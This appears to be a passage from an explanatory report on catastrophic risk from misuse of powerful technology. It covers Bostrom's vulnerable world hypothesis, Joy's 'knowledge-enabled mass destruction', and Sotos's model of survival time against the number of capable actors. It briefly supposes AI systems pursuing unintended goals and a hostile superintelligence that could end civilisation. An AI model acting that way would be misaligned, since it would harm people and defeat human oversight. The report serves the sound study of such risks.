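# Powerful technology in dangerous hands: catastrophic risk from many actors and from few

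## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the lasting breakdown of society. New technology can raise that risk in two ways through the people who use it. A lone biologist with a grudge or a small group such as a cult could gain the means to kill millions. Or a ruler or company could gain so much power that nobody can resist it or take it away.

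Both versions start from the observation that technology lets fewer people do more, but they differ on the remedy. Someone who worries about the cult will want dangerous tools guarded and limited to a few people, which is exactly what someone who worries about the ruler wants to avoid. The debate is about how large each danger is and to what extent protection against one increases the other.

Misuse is harm that a person or organisation causes with a technology that works as they intend. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more people, groups or states. Power concentration means that one person or a small group holds power that others can no longer check. Existential risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

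Writers set different thresholds for "catastrophic". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses the word for a risk that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, but leaves recovery possible. The threshold counts people affected, not deaths, so mass unemployment could qualify. Existential risk does not require mass death either. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) separates extinction from an irreversible and severe loss in quality of life, which it calls stagnation. Its example is a North Korea that grew into a world government and kept absolute control until the Earth became unlivable. Most people might live out their lives under such a regime, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe, which is why this report covers the concentration of power.

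### How powerful, and in how many hands

Arguments about dangerous technology often fail to separate how much harm one user can do with it from how many people can get hold of it. Rifles are everywhere, but each one does limited damage. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, millions of guns do not matter unless you also have a million soldiers. Only a handful of governments own nuclear weapons, but *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a study of nuclear weapons and democracy, points out that these can destroy a country in minutes with very few people involved. People who worry about small groups fear a third case, a technology roughly as powerful as a nuclear weapon and roughly as available as a rifle. Engineered pathogens are the usual candidate.

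How destructive a weapon is and how many actors hold it can change independently. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945. By 1949 the Soviet Union had tested one too, which doubled the number of holders without requiring a more destructive weapon. Sometimes a government gives up a powerful weapon because it does not expect to remain the only holder. According to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the United States abandoned biological weapons because they would take an enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, and they could end up with rogue nations or terrorists.

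A single technology can also raise both fears. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Deudney sets out the case for abolishing nuclear weapons. Part of that case is that weapons or materials may leak from states to a potentially large number of cults, criminal gangs and revolutionary movements. Another part is that keeping an arsenal has already made nuclear states "monarchic and despotic", more secretive and less answerable to their voters. The scholar Elaine Scarry presses this second argument hardest. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy*, she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people annihilate a very large number, and she argues that they have changed the nature of government. A legislature cannot debate and authorise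 a war that may be over within the hour. The argument seems right about who decides on a launch, but one can doubt that this amounts to despotism, since voters in several nuclear states still remove their leaders at elections.

### A tool does nothing without an agent

Power and availability describe only the tool. Torres complained in 2016 that the literature on existential risk had studied the tools in detail but mentioned their possible users only in passing, as "psychopaths" or "terrorists". A tool can destroy the world only if an agent, meaning any entity able to choose its own actions, uses it.

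Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could each wipe out its dominant species, but that species almost never resorts to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its dominant species is warmongering. Torres argues that Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though X has more technologies that could destroy it.

The conclusion holds for deliberate destruction. It is less secure for accidents, because gentle beings surrounded by doomsday devices can still drop one, and Torres grants that error would be the main threat in X. The example also gives each world a single temperament. Humanity has a wide spread of temperaments, and once a tool is widely available the most dangerous few may matter more than the average. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this spread of motives one of the conditions of his vulnerable world hypothesis.)

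Torres mainly divides agents into those who mean to cause the disaster ("terror") and those who do not ("error"). A slightly finer division, into four types, makes the later arguments easier to follow.

A malicious actor intends to cause harm. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to set off a final world war. The attack killed 12 people and sickened up to 5,000.

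A reckless actor does not want the harm but knowingly runs the risk of it for the sake of something else. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy recounts that a revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, and that they went ahead. With some 2.3 billion people then alive, odds like that work out at about 7,000 expected deaths. (Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm, said that he was later able to rule the possibility out altogether, so the label fits what the physicists believed better than what they actually risked.)

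A mistaken actor neither wants nor foresees the harm they cause. For example, staff at a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention laboratory accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of H5N1 bird flu.

An unstable actor is someone whose aims or judgement are so distorted by delusion or an all-consuming grievance that ordinary self-interest no longer predicts what they will do. In 2004, Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had lost a zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer and destroyed several buildings in the town. He believed God had asked him to do it, and he was the only person who died.

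Each of these types can appear on either side of the debate, since a president can be unstable and a hobbyist can make a mistake. The labels matter because remedies work on some types and not others. The threat of punishment may deter a reckless company, but it does nothing to prevent an honest slip with a pipette. Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential disaster by accident than would ever do so on purpose. If even a small percentage of the 9.3 billion people then projected for 2050 had a home biology laboratory, the chance of an accidental release might be unacceptable even if nobody intended harm.

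### From Joy's essay to AI

The modern form of the first fear goes back to an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy contrasted new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needed rare raw materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, he thought, would need neither large plants nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because a bomb goes off only once, while an organism or a tiny robot can copy itself. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and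 he saw no realistic answer except relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

Joy thought molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, would quite likely arrive within 20 years, and they have not. So his case now relies on biology, and on the claim that knowledge is the scarce ingredient there, which he asserted more than he showed.

The essay also contains the second fear, though readers tend to remember only the first. Joy quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with mail bombs. Kaczynski argued that if humans keep control of intelligent machines, "a tiny elite" will control the large systems and will have no use for everyone else, because human labour will no longer be needed. Joy calls Kaczynski criminally insane but admits he sees some merit in the reasoning.

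In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees warned of threats from small groups through error as well as terror, and gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Deudney supplied the term "omniviolence" in the title of a chapter for *The Limits of Constitutional Democracy* (2010). Torres later explained the term to a general audience in a Nautilus article, *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019). Omniviolence can result when technology lets anyone attack anyone, anywhere, at scale. Torres measures it by the ratio of killers to killed, which falls as each attacker becomes able to kill more people.

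Russell's drone scenario, which the article quotes, shows how far the ratio might drop. Three people write a program and load about ten million one-inch drones, each carrying a gram of explosive, into three trucks bound for New York. If one drone in ten finds a target, they kill a million people. This estimate leaves out the city's response and assumes that three people could buy ten million armed drones. Torres concedes part of this, accepting that defensive technology may stay ahead. The offence–defence balance is the usual term for how the resources needed to attack compare with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

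A low ratio of killers to killed is also what Scarry objects to in nuclear weapons. The ratio measures what a few people can do, not how many such groups there are, so a falling ratio alone is evidence for either fear.

Some of the drone technology now exists. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites press reports that for much of the year to September 2025, Ukrainian forces used AI software to let groups of drones coordinate their strikes under limited human oversight, the first known routine use of swarms in combat. Drug cartels also use advanced drones, and some reportedly slipped operatives into Ukraine to train. The same study suggests that the effect on terrorism may be muted because terrorist groups may care more about local objectives than about killing on a catastrophic scale, a reason that depends on the groups' motives and not on how capable the drones are.

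AI belongs to this lineage but is more general than any single weapon. Joy's extreme individual still had to learn genetics, whereas an AI system that can explain, plan and troubleshoot in any field could supply whatever skill a person lacks. Grey and Segerie describe this change as the removal of bottlenecks, so that one motivated person with AI help might manage what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. Researchers call the measurable part of this effect "uplift", meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with other available sources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used Joy's phrase "surprising and terrible empowerment" in the heading of his section on destructive misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as the blogger madplay notes in *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*.

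### Where AI risk taxonomies put human misuse

Researchers usually classify AI risks first by cause. Grey and Segerie use three categories. In misuse, a person intends harm, and the AI system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Systemic risk arises from the way AI becomes part of economies and governments, and produces harms that no single actor planned.

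Bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons are classed as misuse with little dispute. Power concentration is harder to classify. Grey and Segerie list it as a systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on machines. Amodei treats it as a kind of misuse. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his labels "misuse for destruction", where the main concern is small actors, and "misuse for seizing power", where the main concern is large ones.

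The disagreement is mostly about which scenario people have in mind. If a general uses AI to carry out a coup, someone planned it, and Grey and Segerie's definition of misuse, which includes states and corporations, would cover it. If a few companies come to run most of an economy because their products are better, no one need have planned it. The choice of heading still matters because it suggests where to intervene. A culprit can be stopped or deterred, but unplanned concentration calls for something like competition law or public ownership, and a search for culprits would miss it. Grey and Segerie admit that the boundaries between categories are blurry, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category.

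### AI in late 2026

AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) that the public can use come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,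 run and alter, are Chinese and some months behind.

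## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Joy worried mainly about extreme individuals, and Scarry about leaders with nuclear weapons. Nick Bostrom's framework in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers both. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one so far, although the European inventions that made ocean crossings and conquest possible did something similar to the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent anything.

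### Easy nukes

The paper's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

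Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. If he persuaded President Roosevelt to shut every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would find the answer for themselves. Confiscating the ingredients would not work much better, since no modern society can do without metal. Before long, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments survive by banning the materials, raiding homes and executing offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build another bomb.

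Nuclear bombs are out of most people's reach because nobody knows an easy way to make the fissile material, not because the energy is expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne blast would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. No physicist in 1933 could have known that fissile material would be so hard to make.

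### The hypothesis, its conditions and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

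That condition has three parts. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would "act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

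The word "semi-anarchic" refers to disorder among individuals as well as among states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. A society can live with this as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people, and it is over twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. An attack that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe by most standards, but it would fall far below Bostrom's threshold. He set the threshold short of extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections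 to drastic countermeasures, and he thought occasional region-wide destruction would already do that. He also defines a stricter version, about existential catastrophe, but sets it aside.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

Easy nukes are the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" will very probably devastate civilisation with it. This residual consists of people who would want to blow up a city even if it caused them great harm. Such people are rare, but once enough people are able to use the technology, they will include some who want to do this.

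Type-2a vulnerabilities involve a few powerful actors whose motives may be ordinary. In his example, "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a different Cold War. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack because enough of their weapons, especially those on submarines, would survive it. In Bostrom's version, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are very hard to detect, so whichever side fired first would come through relatively unharmed, or might believe that it would. Each government would then have a reason to attack for fear that the other would attack first. Bostrom sees a possible parallel in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

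In a Type-2b vulnerability, nobody can cause devastation alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming rather than three. Each person gains a little by burning fuel, but together these small acts ruin everyone. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that half.

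In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology causes catastrophe by accident. The Manhattan Project's scientists correctly predicted that the first atomic test, in 1945, would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test would yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. If the atmosphere had been flammable, and that had been as easy to miss as the lithium reaction, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

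Even this is not a pure case of Type-0, because fear of a Nazi bomb might have pushed the project's leaders to go ahead even if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. A rivalry that pushes people into such a gamble belongs under Type-2a. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck that would strike even people who cooperated well and took ordinary care. His cleaner example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) recount in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that fears of this kind about a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, prompted a detailed technical report. Bostrom regards the chance of such a disaster as negligible on current analysis, and thinks that if one did happen, it would more likely be because the analysis had a hidden flaw.

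Wide access is the problem in only one of the four types, Type-1. Restricting a weapon to two governments removes that danger but not the danger of a safe first strike.

The typology only partly covers the fear of concentrated power. In an endnote, Bostrom considers rulers who kill much of their own population once an AI police force can put down any revolt and robots can replace the workers. He classes this as Type-2a, but adds that the same technology would weaken the motive, since such rulers could keep power without mass killing and would have wealth to spare. A permanent tyranny that kept its subjects alive and reasonably well off would not count as devastation under the main definition. Only the existential version, which includes permanently blighting humanity's potential, could cover the kind of stagnation Torres describes. Bostrom mostly treats tyranny as a possible downside of the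 surveillance and global governance that would guard against black balls.

### How ease and destructiveness trade off

A Type-1 technology does not have to be both extremely easy to use and extremely destructive. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not amount to a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably fall within a few years.

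The two cases differ in how many teams must succeed. Bombs would have to go off in hundreds of cities, while one release of the pathogen is enough. But if anybody could make a city-destroying bomb at home, hundreds of successes would become likely. The bombers would not have to coordinate, because the destruction would add up even if each acted alone, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so groups willing to try do exist. In the bio-doom example, Bostrom stipulates that a modest team could make something so lethal, but whether biology allows that is an empirical question.

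### Why fewer willing attackers might not help much

Bostrom thinks that making fewer people want to destroy things would reduce Type-1 risk surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

The reason is uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Devastation follows if the number of people willing and able to attack, N, is at least as large as the number needed, K. Nobody knows K before the technology exists, so Bostrom spreads his probability evenly over orders of magnitude (a log-uniform prior). K is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

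If K could be anything from 1 to 10^m, the chance that N attackers are enough is log N divided by m, using base-10 logarithms. Halving N subtracts log 2, about 0.3, from log N, so the risk falls by a proportion of 0.3 divided by log N. That is a 10 per cent reduction for 1,000 willing attackers, where log N is 3, and 5 per cent for a million, where log N is 6. Bostrom does not spell out these steps, but they reproduce his range.

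Bostrom's estimates make the result less strange. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which today would mean over 8,000 people. He also treats it as roughly equally likely that a new technology would let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would take about 1,200 attackers if each killed one million people, about 120 if each killed ten million, and fewer at the higher levels. Either 8,000 attackers or 4,000 would be more than enough in every case.

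The estimate depends heavily on the even spread. If K were known to be about 6,000, cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would remove the danger. The calculation also assumes that willing attackers try and succeed. If nearly all attempts fail and a single success is enough, each attacker adds a small separate chance of disaster, so halving the number of attackers can nearly halve the risk.

Small groups are different even on Bostrom's own assumption, since the formula gives a cut of 30 per cent when there are ten willing attackers. Bostrom adds that in the first few years of a technology, only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory may be able to use it. Screening job applicants at those laboratories could then reduce the risk meaningfully and allow more time for other defences.

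### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He claims only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis describes what happens if the semi-anarchic condition persists, so he does not think a vulnerable world is doomed. Much stronger policing and global governance could change that condition. He counts this as a reason in their favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not say whether they would be desirable overall.

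It is hard to say what would settle whether the hypothesis is true. Nielsen contrasts it with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly view in a sense, but even that would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He also notes that no technology is dangerous in isolation. A fire, for example, does far less harm in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials. He reads the hypothesis as a claim about whole sets of technologies and the institutions around them, one that people can judge more or less plausible but cannot test in the usual way.

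### Hanson and the missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, accepted that Bostrom does not claim the actual world is vulnerable. He doubted others' claim that it is becoming vulnerable because guns, germs, computer hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. In support, he quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

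He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. A reader of the post objected that lethality per dollar matters little to a thief, who does not pay to build the weapon.

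The bigger difficulty for Hanson's argument is that easy nukes would not have shown up in a trend. In Bostrom's alternative 1930s, a graph of the damage done by small groups would have stayed flat until somebody worked out how to make them. So the missing trend counts against claims of steadily growing danger but is only weak evidence against the hypothesis itself. However, the historical record then doesn't support the hypothesis either, so it has to rest on judgements about what might be physically possible.

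Hanson also worried about basing policy on extreme cases. Anyone can imagine an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent and an equally unlikely one that it would cause, and weighing the two may be very hard. He wanted writers to look for new drawbacks of governance as well as new benefits. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson seems right to object, since nobody has much experience of how a government with such tools would behave.

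### Whether anyone can look into the urn

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), objects that the urn makes invention look like a lottery. He proposes instead to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. His model is the "tech tree" of strategy games, a chart of which inventions lead to which others. Even a rough map can help, as when a mechanic who knows roughly what each part of a car does routinely finds a fault that a driver might despair of finding among tens of thousands of parts. Ćirković also points to exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow people to build. He argues that the three semi-anarchic conditions matter only after a dangerous technology has been discovered, and that it makes more sense to work on the problem at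 its source. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework.

Bostrom had already amended his urn partly in this direction. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, that elastic bands might tie some of them together, and that many people are reaching in at once. He also names things people should already avoid, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. Ćirković acknowledges the amended urn in a note, as a mild departure from the original picture.

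Mapping looks feasible for technologies close to existing ones. It is harder when the danger depends on science nobody has done yet. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and widespread sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants have never seen fire and would find the idea absurd until their chemists learned enough to see that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight and burn everything in the fire's path. (He made only basic checks of the chemistry.) Nobody could identify that danger without first learning the chemistry, which would also show how to start the fire. A good map of black balls would therefore recreate Szilard's dilemma. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

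Ćirković anticipates the objection that technology is too complex to map, and responds that experts have often called something impossible that later became routine. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples work at least as well against Ćirković's position, because Wright was an expert who misjudged the future of his own technology, and mapping relies on expert judgements like his.

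Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) raises another objection to the urn, which is that some balls may be antidotes to others, as vaccines are to engineered viruses. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing many balls at once improves the odds that the antidote arrives in time, and faster progress could make the world safer. A commenter replied that discovering a technology is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to be in place everywhere all the time. Tabarrok answered that a technology counts as an antidote only if it is cheap enough to overcome that disadvantage. This is a fair definition, but it leaves open whether every dangerous technology has an antidote.

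### Survival and luck

Bostrom claims that humanity has avoided a black ball without any particular care or wisdom: "We have just been lucky." Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove.

Scholars disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it, and President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. He also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of nuclear war was low throughout.

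Easy nukes involve a different sort of luck. Physicists investigated the atom without knowing whether cheap bombs were possible, and such bombs turned out not to be. The physicists were like someone who crosses a road blindfolded and the road turns out to be closed to traffic. He has been careless, but whether he has also been lucky is less clear. The episode supports Bostrom's claim that prudence did not save anyone, but it does not show that disaster was ever likely.

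Tegmark and Bostrom warn that humanity's survival does not show that catastrophes which would leave nobody alive to notice them are rare, because people may have been extremely lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that past records therefore systematically understate how often such catastrophes occur. Teruji Thomas argues against this claim of bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The vulnerable world hypothesis can largely avoid the dispute, because an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave many survivors to record it. There is no record of a self-inflicted disaster on that scale, which is some evidence that black balls have been rare among inventions so far.

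Nielsen points out that people usually find dangerous weapons because they understand enough to know where to look, not by chance. A long period without easy nukes is therefore weak evidence about what scientists could find once they know more.

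## How risk grows with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe

Bostrom thought that halving the number of willing attackers would do little to reduce the risk, because he did not know how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. The risk is easier to calculate if one successful attack is enough.

Suppose N people are each able to cause a catastrophe. In any year each has the same small probability p of doing so, and they act independently. The chance that one particular person does not do it this year is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the world gets through y years is (1 − p)^(Ny). The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives

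median survival time = ln 2 / (−N ln(1 − p)) ≈ 0.69 / (Np)

The approximation holds because −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small. The chance of survival therefore depends almost entirely on the product Np, so having ten times as many people has about the same effect as making each of them ten times as dangerous.

### Sotos's numbers for biology

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this model to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. His two parameters are the number of entities (people, groups or states) that could end a civilisation and each one's yearly probability of doing it, whether from hatred, greed, mental illness or a blunder. He counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, a much deeper collapse than the devastation Bostrom describes.

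To get a number for biology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work published from 2008 to 2015 under the heading "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, comments and news items, 585,004 papers remained, with about 1.56 million author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers.

He treats these authors as people with relevant skills, not as people who could all end civilisation now. If some new technique gave that power to 10,000 people, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 690 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1 per cent after ten. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. To keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent, each of them would need to have less than a one in a billion chance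 per year of ending civilisation, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature. If the number of people with this power grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 195.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, works through some bleaker cases, with p at one in a million. If all 180,000 authors could make a civilisation-ending plague, Np would be 0.18 and the median survival time 3.8 years. If the project also cost a billion dollars, only the 2,755 people and families with that much money could pay for it, and the median would be 251 years. At ten billion dollars, only 228 could, and the median would be about 3,000 years.

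Sotos assumed the one-in-a-million probability, which nobody has measured, and thinks it is probably too low. But if all 180,000 authors had had this power since the end of 2015, each with that probability of using it in a year, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe would have been only about 14 per cent. Either most of them cannot do it or they are much less likely to do it than he assumed. The first seems more plausible, since writing five papers on genetic techniques is a long way from building and releasing a weapon.

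The benefit of reducing N depends on how high the risk already is. Halving the 2,755 holders would cut the risk over a century from 24 to 13 per cent. Halving the 180,000 would leave the risk above 99.9 per cent and delay the likely date of a catastrophe by about four years.

### A few dangerous holders against many safer ones

One dangerous holder can add more risk than thousands of others combined. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 rich people and families had a 15 per cent chance of causing the plague each year, the median time until it happened would fall from 251 years to 4.2. That one holder would account for about 98 per cent of the risk. Sotos also counts someone with k times the usual probability as k ordinary holders, which works as long as nobody's probability is much above 10 per cent.

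The rule can be used to compare the risk from a few actors with the risk from many. In a purely illustrative example, three governments each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and 30,000 scientists each have a one-in-a-million chance. Either group alone creates a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, which means a median time to catastrophe of about 23 years. Moving the technology from the scientists to the governments would therefore not reduce the risk.

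So in the model alone, the safer arrangement is whichever has the lower total risk, whether the holders are few or many. Anyone arguing for restricting a technology needs some reason to think that the remaining holders are safe enough to make up for their greater power. Sotos counts two people who can end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival time of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly probability of doing so would have to be below 0.035 per cent. Kennedy's estimate for the missile crisis alone was hundreds of times higher, although not every nuclear war would end civilisation.

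The comparison also covers only sudden destruction, so it leaves out the danger of a permanent tyranny.

Sotos applies his rule to AI as well. A hostile superintelligence with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation would add as much risk as 50,000 scientists who each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing so. In 2021, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, he thought the scientists were the nearer danger, because software far short of superintelligence could help them.

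### Where the assumptions fail

Real people do not act independently. A war or a published recipe can make many of them more dangerous at once, and attackers copy each other. For a given p, this clustering makes a catastrophe less likely in any one year. In the extreme case where one rare event would set off all 30,000 scientists together, the yearly risk would be one in a million instead of 3 per cent.

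Rivalry has a different effect, because it makes p depend on N. In Bostrom's safe first strike, each government is dangerous because the other exists. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies racing to build artificial general intelligence put more into speed and less into safety when the same resources are spread over more companies. Consolidation can improve matters in some versions of the model. The model concerns accidents by developers, not misuse, but it shows how adding a competitor could raise the risk by more than the risk the newcomer itself poses.

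The probability p will not stay constant either, and nobody knows what it is. Sotos writes that allowing p to vary around its average would only shorten survival. This is right if p varies between people, but uncertainty about p itself raises the estimated chance of long survival. Suppose there are 10,000 holders, and p is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Using the average in the formula gives less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a century. The true chance is about 50 per cent, because survival is almost certain if p is the lower number. A single best guess for p can therefore make the long-run outlook seem much worse than the evidence warrants.

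Sotos also assumes that the first attempt always works, so he ignores near misses, which might frighten governments into action. In an earlier model that he describes, by Cooper (2013), a single attack is not enough to end humanity. Each of ten billion people has one chance in ten million per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population, and humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. At that rate there would be about a thousand releases in the first year, so civilisation would collapse near the start, and for nearly all of the 8,000 years there must be few people left and few attackers among them.

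Better defences would reduce the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Sotos doubts that they could keep that number at zero for long, since a defence against one germ may be useless against the next. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 letters, so changing three of them can produce some 12 trillion variants, though he accepts that only a small fraction would behave differently. Some protections, such as keeping people apart, don't require knowing which germ is spreading. Defenders can also improve, as they may in computer security by using the same AI tools as attackers.

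It helps to split p into three parts:

p = w × c × f

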